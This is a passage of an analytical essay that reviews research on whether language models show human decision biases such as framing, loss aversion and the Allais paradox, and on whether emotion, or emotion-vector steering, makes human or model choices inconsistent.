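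They then measured 32 biases, including framing, anchoring, loss aversion and the certainty effect, which is the excessive attraction of a sure thing. Some of the 32, such as stereotyping, are not decision anomalies. Most of the tests compared a neutral question with one that contained something likely to bias the answer. In the anchoring test, for example, the model had to allocate a share of a budget or other resource, and the second version first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. If a model answers 50% to the neutral question and 70% to the other, its score is

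(70 − 50) / 70 ≈ 0.29.

A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the opposite of the human bias.

Each model's 32 scores work like coordinates, so the researchers could measure how far apart any two models were. The silhouette score shows how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

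(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average silhouette score over all models is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, and higher is better. The Davies-Bouldin index measures how similar the groups are, and lower is better. The last column below shows the silhouette calculation repeated with a separate score for each test scenario. K-means searches for two groups without using information about how the models were trained.

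| Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | Davies-Bouldin | Silhouette by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 2.753 | 2.036 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.651 | 2.648 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.069 | 3.285 | 0.006 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 2.530 | 1.850 | 0.052 |

Grouping by pretrained model scored better than grouping by instruction data on every measure. K-means clustering of the scenario scores, without these labels, also separated the models by pretrained model, with only two out of place. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning only adjusts them.

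The effect is small, though. A silhouette score of 0.104 is much closer to complete overlap than to separate groups. On average, models with different bases were about 12% further apart than models with the same base, compared with about 4% for instruction data.

The overall pattern also hides differences between biases. These are the average scores over three seeds for four of the biases most relevant here:

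| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing clearly follows the pretrained model. Loss aversion follows the instruction data, since both models showed it after training on Tulu-2 and neither did after training on Flan. I put little weight on this one row, because the researchers treat scores within about 0.09 of zero as indistinguishable from zero, and the OLMo developers' own model, also tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02 for loss aversion. Still, the row is a reason not to apply the general conclusion to every anomaly. Tuning a model as an assistant can also create biases.

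The study traces most of the difference between these models to pretraining, but it doesn't show that human text is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, two pretrained models with much more similar designs. Grouping the six by pretrained model again produced better-separated clusters than grouping them by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014 respectively. That makes architecture a less likely explanation, although six models is a very small sample.

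All four pretrained models learned mostly from human writing, so comparing them cannot show what would happen without it. To find out, researchers would need to pretrain the same architecture on different bodies of text, ideally some that include inconsistent human choices and some that don't. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several bodies of text but judged it too expensive.

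### Copying people from a prompt

Researchers can test imitation more easily by describing people's choices in a prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) did this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In some prompts, they told the model that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

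Both models leaned towards the currency that people liked. When the sure amount was 10, equal to the value of the lottery, 37.5% of runs took the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, half the value of the lottery, 17% of runs still made the same pair of choices.

Favouring Tenits could be reasonable if people have an unstated reason to prefer them. So Yechiam and Tarabeih also ran a version in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People who want more money would make that choice anyway, so it gives almost no evidence that they prefer Tenits as a currency. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for them every time. But the prompt encouraged this inference by first stating that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. Human readers might well have drawn the same conclusion,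 but the study had no human comparison group.

The next experiment concerned loss aversion. The models read about a fictitious study in which people were either loss-averse or the reverse, and then decided whether to accept each of several gambles. The gambles were coin tosses that would win $6 or lose a stated amount, from $2 to $7.

Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated lambda from the point at which a model stopped accepting. An agent that values every dollar equally, but weighs losses lambda times as much as gains, accepts a gamble when

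½ × 6 > ½ × lambda × loss, or lambda < 6 / loss.

Suppose it accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects a possible loss of $5. The first answer means lambda is below 6/4 = 1.5, and the second means lambda is above 6/5 = 1.2. The researchers take the midpoint, 1.35.

After reading a report of a fictitious study about loss-averse people, GPT-4o had an average lambda of 1.26 if the study had 10,583 participants and 1.22 if it had 43. After reading about people who sought out risky gains, its lambda was 1.07 with either sample size. Qwen's lambda was 1.74 after the report on loss-averse people and about 0.93 after the other, with almost no difference between sample sizes.

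I think this insensitivity to sample size is weaker evidence of shallow copying than Yechiam and Tarabeih take it to be. If 60% of a sample rejects a gamble, the best single guess about people in general is roughly 60%, whether the sample has 43 people or 10,583. Only the confidence in that guess should differ, because the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points with the smaller sample and half a point with the larger. The stronger objection is that the models had no good reason to follow either sample, because other people's dislike of a gamble doesn't change what it pays.

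In the last experiment, the models read the abstract of a real scientific paper before choosing. One abstract reported an average human lambda of 1.96 across 150 studies and described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's lambda was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after reading this one, and 1.04 after reading another that reported a human lambda of 1.07. Qwen's lambda changed in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 after the second abstract to 1.17 after the first.

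GPT-4o's unprompted lambda of 1.09 is almost exactly what an agent with no loss aversion would get by this method if it declined fair bets. Such an agent should accept a possible loss of $5 but may reasonably turn down a possible loss of $6, which would make the bet fair. Its lambda would then be (6/5 + 6/6) / 2, or 1.1. A lambda of 1.79 is close to that of an agent that accepts a possible loss of $3 but rejects $4, and so refuses a gamble worth $1 on average.

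The unprompted result is evidence against a simple version of the inheritance argument. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about loss aversion, but the model showed almost no loss aversion until a prompt mentioned it. Training after pretraining may have suppressed the pattern without removing the model's ability to reproduce it.

The experiment tests copying from a prompt, which doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't show that loss-averse text in training makes a model loss-averse. The prompt also told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer as the people in the paper would. In a further test, GPT-4o answered all the gambles at once instead of one after another, and the reported human behaviour affected only its answer to the fair bet, where accepting and rejecting have the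 same expected value.

### A human-looking bias with another cause

A model can also match people's average choices without copying how they reached them. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and had to learn the payoffs from experience, seeing after every round what both options had paid.

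In one task, the safe option always paid nothing. The risky option paid 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, as though they gave the rare loss too little weight. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history. In a second task with the signs reversed, the risky option was slightly better than the safe one, but people chose it only 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. These averages show that people and models neglected rare events in similar ways, but they don't prove incoherence, because some utility function could fit both preferences.

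The order of the models' choices was very different from people's. The models mostly picked whichever option had done better in the previous round. Across four tasks, their choices matched this rule between 78% and 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. The rule is enough to produce the neglect of rare events, because the risky option in the first task does better in nine rounds out of ten.

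People responded least to a rare event three rounds after it happened, then became more sensitive to it again, as if they thought another was due. They were also more likely to switch after a surprise, even when the surprise favoured the choice they had just made. In the first task, people who had chosen the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, but only 48% of the time after seeing it gain 1. Neither pattern appeared in the models. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people look for patterns in the sequence, which these models apparently did not do.

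In half of their runs, the models received the full list of past payoffs in every prompt and still relied mainly on the latest round, so a lack of stored information doesn't explain the result. Imitation is also an unlikely explanation, because copying people's choices should have reproduced some of their round-by-round pattern. People also rarely write out a hundred consecutive choices and payoffs, so the models would have had little to copy. Both models are old, and newer ones may well calculate the averages.

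### Networks trained without human choices

The cleanest way to distinguish imitation from rediscovery is to train a network without data on human choices and see whether it still develops a human decision anomaly. Two studies come close to this.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small transformer on a million sums of the kind needed to calculate expected values. Its training data contained no ordinary text and no decisions. In one version, the numbers followed frequencies from everyday life. The probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, as they are when people describe chances in English. The amounts followed the pattern that Stewart, Chater and Brown had found in payments from British bank accounts, where the frequency of an amount x is roughly proportional to

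x^−0.945.

With this pattern, payments between £10 and £20 are almost as common as those between £100 and £200. So if people value an amount by its rank, each doubling adds about the same value, and an extra pound matters less as the amount grows.

The researchers reduced the trained network's internal representation of each number to a point on a line. The results resembled the curves that psychologists use to describe human choice. Each additional unit of gain or loss had a smaller effect, and the curve was steeper for losses, with a loss-aversion coefficient (lambda) of 1.4, compared with the classic human estimate of 2.25. Networks trained on evenly spread numbers showed fewer of these distortions.

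Curves like these can produce the common-ratio effect. In the curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted, a gain of x has the value x^0.42, and a probability p counts as

w(p) = p^0.58 / (p^0.58 + (1 − p)^0.58)^(1/0.58).

This makes a 90% chance count as about 68%, a 10% chance as 19.1% and a 9% chance as 18.2%. Suppose an agent using these curves chooses between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $2 million. In units of a million, the sure amount has a value of 1 and the gamble about 0.68 × 2^0.42, or 0.91, so the agent takes the sure amount. If the choice is instead between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $2 million, the values are about 0.19 and 0.24, so it takes the 9% chance. If the larger prize were $5 million, as in Arbital's version, the agent would take the riskier option both times and be consistent.

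The network made no choices, however. Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the human data to predict people's choices from the network's internal representations. Training the network on everyday frequencies rather than evenly spread numbers improved these predictions only slightly. In the largest set of risky choices, it raised the share of variation explained from 56.4% to 57.7%, measured on choices not used in the fitting.

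The results don't confirm decision by sampling's explanation of loss aversion either. That explanation depends on small losses being more common than small gains. Zhu and colleagues used the same distribution for the amounts they added and subtracted, so something else must have made the curve steeper for losses.

The other study used agents that did make choices. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, first had Claude v1.3, an early language model, play imaginary slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. They described its learning with a standard formula from psychology:

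new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The learning rate α determines how far one result changes the estimate. Schubert and colleagues fitted one rate for results better than expected and another for results worse than expected. Claude's rates were 0.87 and 0.10. If it expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise its estimate to about 47 cents, but a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. People have a similar but weaker optimism in such games.

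Two other features matched earlier human results. When Claude could see what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, it learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones, which would tend to confirm its choice. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt described someone else as playing.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch to win as much as possible on slot machines with random odds. These networks received only past choices, rewards and basic task information. They had no human data to imitate but still developed all three patterns.

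This is the best evidence here for rediscovery, but the pattern may not be an anomaly. The researchers regard it as a rational way to play these games and suggest that the human optimism may not be a bias. They also caution that some other process could produce the difference between the fitted rates.

There is a specific reason to take that caution seriously. Networks trained in this way should come close to ideal Bayesian learning, and an ideal learner has no such asymmetry in its beliefs. If every chance of winning is equally likely at the start, then after w wins in n plays it estimates the chance of a win as

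(w + 1) / (n + 2).

After n plays, the ideal learner moves its estimate the same fraction of the way toward the next result, 1/(n + 3), whether that result is a win or a loss. So the trained networks may differ from the ideal learner, or two fixed learning rates may be a poor summary of a more complicated strategy.

The networks also won more than either Claude or the human participants. If the asymmetry is real, optimization pressure produced it, and there is no reason to expect more training on the same games to reduce it.

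## Emotion as a cause of inconsistent choice

An emotion that comes and goes can make a person's choices inconsistent. Suppose a trader values a 50% chance of $100 at $50 when calm and at $20 when frightened. The trader might buy that chance for $45 on a calm day and sell it for $25 on a frightening one, losing $20 for certain each time. A strong but constant emotion can leave choices consistent. A person who is always terrified of losing money may refuse almost every gamble, and a very cautious utility function could fit those refusals.

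Emotions that people expect to feel can also matter. Take Arbital's version of Allais's problem, and suppose that someone gives $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. A 90% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which beats the certain million. But if this person gambles and loses, they will know that they gave up a certain million. If that regret costs them 1, the gamble is worth only

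1.08 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.98,

so they take the million. In the second choice, they would never learn whether the other gamble would have won, so they expect no regret. They take the 9% chance of $5 million, which is worth 0.108 against 0.1. Without regret, they would take the riskier option both times and be consistent. Even with regret, they are inconsistent only if losing with regret and losing without it count as the same outcome.

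### People with damage to emotional areas

If emotion causes decision anomalies, people with weaker emotional reactions should show fewer of them. In 2005, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*. They compared 15 patients who had damage to brain areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala, which researchers often associate with fear, with 19 healthy people and 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

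Everyone started with $20 and decided 20 times whether to invest $1 in a coin toss that returned either $2.50 or nothing. Each $1 investment returned $1.25 on average, and a person who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20. The table shows how often each group invested.

| Group | All rounds | After losing a toss | After winning a toss |
|---|---|---|---|
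| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% |

Turning down a favourable bet can be ordinary caution. Betting less often after a loss is harder to justify, because each coin toss is independent and losing $1 barely changes anyone's wealth. The patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion didn't react this way. Their higher earnings don't show that they had better judgement, though, because the game favoured taking risks.

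In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs addressed this problem by studying two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Both responded normally to changes in a gamble's expected value and risk, but they were far less loss-averse than similar people without the damage. Caltech's account of the study gives the example of a coin toss that wins $20 or loses $15. Most people refuse this bet, which implies a lambda above 20/15, or about 1.33. The two patients accepted gambles like this one much more often.

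Two people are a very small sample, and brain imaging results are mixed. In *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, Canessa and Motterlini (2013) cite an earlier imaging study that linked loss aversion to a reward area and found no role for the amygdala. They also cite an experiment in which people who deliberately regulated their emotions became less loss-averse and had a weaker amygdala response to losses. This experiment is useful because the participants were healthy and the experimenters changed the emotional response instead of only measuring it.

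The evidence that emotion causes framing effects is weaker. In an imaging experiment by De Martino and colleagues (2006), the amygdala was more active when people followed the frame, choosing the safe option when the wording stressed winning and the risky one when it stressed losing. *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* adds that people less prone to framing had more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. Both results are correlations, so the amygdala might respond to the choice without causing it.

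In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (2010), Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues tested this on twin sisters with a rare disease that had damaged the amygdala on both sides. In a typical trial, a sister received €50 and chose between a sure amount and a 20% chance of keeping it all. The sure option was worded either as keeping €10 or as losing €40. The sisters showed a close to normal framing effect. They gambled 15 and 18 percentage points more often when the sure option was worded as a loss, compared with an average difference of 22.6 points among 20 healthy women.

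The disease starts early in life, so other parts of the sisters' brains may have taken over the amygdala's role. But according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, later imaging work found no direct role for the amygdala in framing, which also counts against the original explanation.

*Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that people with this dementia, which damages the front of the brain and blunts emotion, don't show the paradox. The researchers suggest that the patients may not anticipate regret, though they can't rule out a more general problem with processing rewards. The result is less striking because many groups of healthy people don't show the paradox either.

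### When weaker emotion makes choices worse

Shiv and colleagues' 15 patients had all done poorly on another test, the Iowa gambling task. The player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are so large that the player loses money on them in the long run. The other two pay $50 a card and have smaller penalties, so the player comes out ahead. Nobody tells the player which decks are which.

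Healthy people gradually move to the good decks. The review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes the original 1994 finding that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, keep choosing the bad decks even after repeated losses. The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily signals steer people away from options that have hurt them before. On this account, the patients may know which decks are bad but choose them anyway because they lack the warning signal.

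Later work has cast doubt on the hypothesis. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work suggesting that bodily reactions often accompany or follow conscious knowledge of the decks. In some studies, IQ also predicted performance better than measures of emotional intelligence did. The patients' poor results are fairly well established, but a lack of feeling may not be the cause.

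A player who cares only about the next card could consistently prefer the $100 decks, so choosing from a bad deck isn't necessarily incoherent. Earlier studies reported more circular preferences in patients with ventromedial damage, although *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review, describes these effects as small. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had people choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles to test whether such patients' preferences were only more changeable, rather than circular. The patients' choices varied more than other people's but were consistent with transitive preferences.

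Damage in this part of the brain can also reduce bias. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with damage on both sides. They had to learn which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, and brain damage reduced such biases.

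Losing emotional signals therefore seems to remove some anomalies while making choices less stable, and it can make learning from experience much harder. This is evidence against expecting an agent to be coherent just because it lacks emotion. The evidence applies less to machines than to people, however, because a patient's brain developed to work with signals it later lost, while a system that never had them may have learned to choose without them.

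### What a language model has

A language model has no body, so it can't have the bodily signals in Damasio's theory. But it writes about feelings, and it has internal patterns of activity that represent emotions. Either could affect its choices, and researchers can test this without settling whether the model feels anything.

What models say they would feel is a poor guide to what they choose. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Most models gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses, although people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains close to +50 and large losses only about −25.

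If Gemini chose by these ratings, it would accept a coin toss that wins £6 or loses £12, because the average of +50 and −25 is well above zero, even though the bet has an expected loss of £3. But Gemini and four other models almost always followed expected value, accepting at most 10% of the gambles that were worth less than the sure alternative. Across the nine models with instruction tuning or similar training, lambda ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. The models' own ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

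Two of the models' ratings became almost proportional to the amounts when they rated all the outcomes in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models rate gains so highly because positive words are more common than negative ones in human writing. This would mean the models have copied how people write about money rather than how people feel about it. Llama 3.1 405B, a model without instruction tuning, showed the same tilt toward gains, which fits that explanation.

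Internal representations of emotion have a clearer effect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a list of numbers that represents the emotion inside the model. Steering means adding such a vector to the model's activity while it runs.

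The researchers then had the model choose between activities, using every ordered pair from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They steered the model while it processed the names of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the size of the shift closely matched how well that emotion's activity had predicted the model's preferences before steering.

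Changing the representation changed the choice, which is good evidence for a functional analogue of emotion. It isn't yet evidence of an anomaly, because steering made some activities more attractive, and a model with the new preferences could still be coherent. The added vectors were also large, about half the typical size of the model's internal activity.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text, although the model could look back at earlier parts of the conversation. A person who has just lost a bet may stay nervous for several rounds, as Shiv and colleagues' healthy participants perhaps did, but a model would have to reconstruct its nervousness from the text each time.

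Emotion vectors also exist in small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports them in nine models from five families, and steering changed the output of a model with only 124 million weights. But changing a model's writing is easier than changing its choices. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, steering towards joy gave the text a happier tone, while steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity.

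### Fear, anger and gambles

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, come closest to testing whether emotion makes a model inconsistent. They mostly used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and induced emotions either by prompting it to pretend to feel them or by steering it with an emotion vector. They then gave it gambles and a set of questions that tested the axioms of expected utility theory.

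With no emotion added, Qwen3 nearly always took the option with the higher expected value and showed little loss aversion. With the fear prompt, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds, and it refused every bet with a possible loss. The anger prompt made it accept some gambles worth less than the sure amount. Fear also tends to reduce risk-taking in people, and anger tends to increase it, but these effects are much smaller than in the model.

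The model's written reasoning suggests why the prompts had such extreme effects. In one sample, a slightly larger version of Qwen3 interpreted the prompt as a request to pretend to be a frightened human, then worked out what such a person would choose. This is imitation, much as GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading that people are. The fear vector had a smaller effect that still depended on the odds. Under the vector, the model risked even a tiny loss only if the gamble offered some extra gain.

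Both methods made the model break the axioms somewhat more often, and stronger emotion had a larger effect. This is the most direct evidence that something like emotion can reduce a model's coherence. But strong steering can also disrupt a model's reasoning. In another sample, a model's output under a strong fear vector drifted from the question it was given to the question of which option was worse. Steering with an unrelated vector of the same size would show how much of the inconsistency comes from fear and how much from the disruption steering causes.

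The unsteered model also showed an anomaly. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, even though the prompt gave no reason to think the unknown chance was worse. A prompt to feel sad strengthened this preference and a sadness vector weakened it, so the effect of sadness depended on how the researchers induced it. To show that emotion causes the preference in the unsteered model, they would need to suppress that model's emotion vectors and see whether the preference shrinks.

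*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar instability in strategic games. Steering sometimes moved choices in the same direction as in humans, but the effects varied with the model and the game and were sometimes the opposite.

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, claims to have reproduced Damasio's result in Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt, and a safe red one. It strongly tended to choose blue. With no information, it chose the safe path 20% of the time, and adding an emotion vector from an earlier experience raised this only to 22%. A written description of what had happened raised it to 52%, and the description and vector together to 80%.

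Each figure comes from only 40 responses, and Glover chose the vector's strength after trying several on the task. About half the outputs at that strength went off topic. The task was also a single choice with a written hint, so it had little in common with learning from a hundred cards. At most, the experiment suggests that an emotion vector can help a weak model act on information in its prompt.

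In ordinary use, nobody injects vectors into a model, so any emotion would have to come from the conversation. Ho and colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task. They had four open-weight models imagine a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion, and then play the game. Each model played in three agent designs that handled past results differently.

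Even without an induced emotion, the agents learned to favour the good decks, and one design learned at about the human pace. They evidently didn't need bodily signals to learn this, though they may have recognised the task, which is famous. The imagined scenes had no significant effect on their choices on average. Anger made one agent based on Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made another based on GPT-oss-20b explore for longer. Neither change reliably led to worse decisions later. In these models, an upsetting conversation did not affect choices as consistently as fear affected the trader's.

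## Sensitivity to how a choice is worded

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. A group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. A second group, of 155, read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

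Both groups chose between the same two programmes. In the group that read about lives saved, 72% chose the sure programme, compared with only 22% in the group that read about deaths. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would choose the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Whether a neural network would share this effect depends on why it happens.

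### Why wording changes people's choices

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording helps to set. Each additional life saved or lost matters less as the total grows. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
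|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 |

The sure programme wins in the first row and the gamble wins in the second. Loss aversion doesn't cause this reversal, because doubling the weight of every loss would double both numbers in the second row and leave the gamble ahead. So a model with a lambda close to 1 could still show a strong framing effect.

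The same paper describes a wording effect that involves no losses. When people chose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the $30. A second group was offered the same choice in a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game, and people had to choose before it began. In this group, 74% chose the "sure" $30. A third group was shown the overall odds, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. The second and third problems have the same prizes and probabilities. People apparently ignored the first stage because their choice didn't affect it.

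On this account, a network should show the human pattern on unfamiliar stories as well as the famous one if it values gains and losses along curves like those of humans and does not first convert the problem into a standard form. It need not have learned these curves from human choices, since Zhu and colleagues found similar ones in a network trained only on arithmetic. The effect should disappear if the network writes out the final outcomes before choosing.

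Emotion is another possible cause of framing effects, although studies of people with amygdala damage give this little support. If something like emotion causes framing effects in a network, the effect should be larger when the choice involves deaths than when it involves damaged equipment, and it should shrink when researchers suppress the network's emotion vectors.

It may also be that a speaker's choice of words carries information. Suppose a surgeon favours half of all possible operations. The surgeon says "90% survive" about four in five of the operations they favour and two in five of the others, and says "10% die" about the rest. A patient who hears "90% survive" should conclude that the surgeon favours the operation with probability

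(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

If the surgeon says "10% die", the same calculation gives 1/4. The survival rate is the same, but the patient has learned something about the surgeon's opinion and could reasonably choose differently.

A network that predicts human text well should learn what speakers tend to mean by their wording. Framing effects that arise this way would not be mistakes, and we would have no reason to expect them to disappear in more capable systems. But the network's answers should stop depending on the wording once it is told that a coin toss decided it.

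### Gains and losses in current models

Early work on language models tested whether their choices were consistent when problems were presented in one way. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in problems about risk, time, sharing and food. Its choices fitted some utility function better than people's did, but the fit worsened when the researchers presented the problems differently. A model can score high on such a test and still show framing effects. For example, it could always put 70% of a budget into the first account under one wording and 30% under another. Each set of choices would be perfectly consistent, but no single utility function would fit both.

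Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, directly tested the effect of gain and loss wording in November 2026. They wrote four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with 600 units at risk (thousands of dollars for the fund). The safe option kept a third of the units, and the risky option kept either all or none. They worded each scenario both as gains and as losses, and each model answered each version 30 times. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

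| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

(The gaps are based on unrounded percentages.) All six effects go in the same direction as in humans, and four are larger than the 50-point gap in the original disease problem.

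The same study also tested 198 students, but their results are harder to interpret. The students saw each topic in only one wording, and the gain-worded topics always came first. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they made the safe choice 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. Differences between the topics, or fatigue, could explain some of that gap. Decisions made after opening more cards showed no clear gap, but the students chose how many cards to open.

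Some models seem to lose the framing effect when given more information (last column of the table), but the information may only have made the safe option look better. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so only their answers under loss wording had much room to change. Another possible explanation is that the models read both descriptions, since one card described outcomes as saved and another as lost. If that removed the effect, the models may have lacked the conversion step that Tversky and Kahneman think people leave out. Cards that favoured neither option would help to separate these explanations.

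All six models answered without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, including several reasoning models, with 360 people on choices between gambles. The reasoning models hardly responded to gain or loss framing, while the other models, which the paper calls conversational, responded more than people did. In pairs of open-weight models from the same family, the version trained in mathematical reasoning behaved much more like an agent that maximizes its expected payoff.

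The comparison with people may not carry over to the disease problem because of how the test scores framing. A model scores highest if it picks one gamble when the outcomes are gains and the other when they are losses. That makes sense if the loss version turns every gain into an equal loss, because an agent that maximizes expected payoff should then reverse its choice. But someone who prefers the safer option for gains and the riskier one for losses would also reverse, and would score well despite having the attitudes to risk that produce the framing effect in the disease problem.

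The gambles also had a best answer by expected payoff, which a model can find by calculating. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so calculation doesn't favour either one and the wording could still affect the choice.

### Effects in other directions

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found wording effects in both directions in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On the original disease problem, Jev picked the sure programme in all 500 runs under gain wording and in 97% under loss wording. Loss wording had a much larger effect on Jev's probabilities, raising the gamble's by 34 points on average, the same direction as in people. On an edited version, loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points.

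A single pair of curves for gains and losses would not easily produce both results. The changes matter in practice even when the chosen option stays the same, because software may act automatically when a probability is above a threshold and pass the case to a person when it is below.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues found in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026) that loss wording made seven models' advice more cautious, the reverse of its effect on people in the disease problem. But their prompts gave the chance that a single action would succeed or fail, and people are also less likely to choose surgery when they read its death rate rather than its survival rate, so the effect may have a human counterpart.

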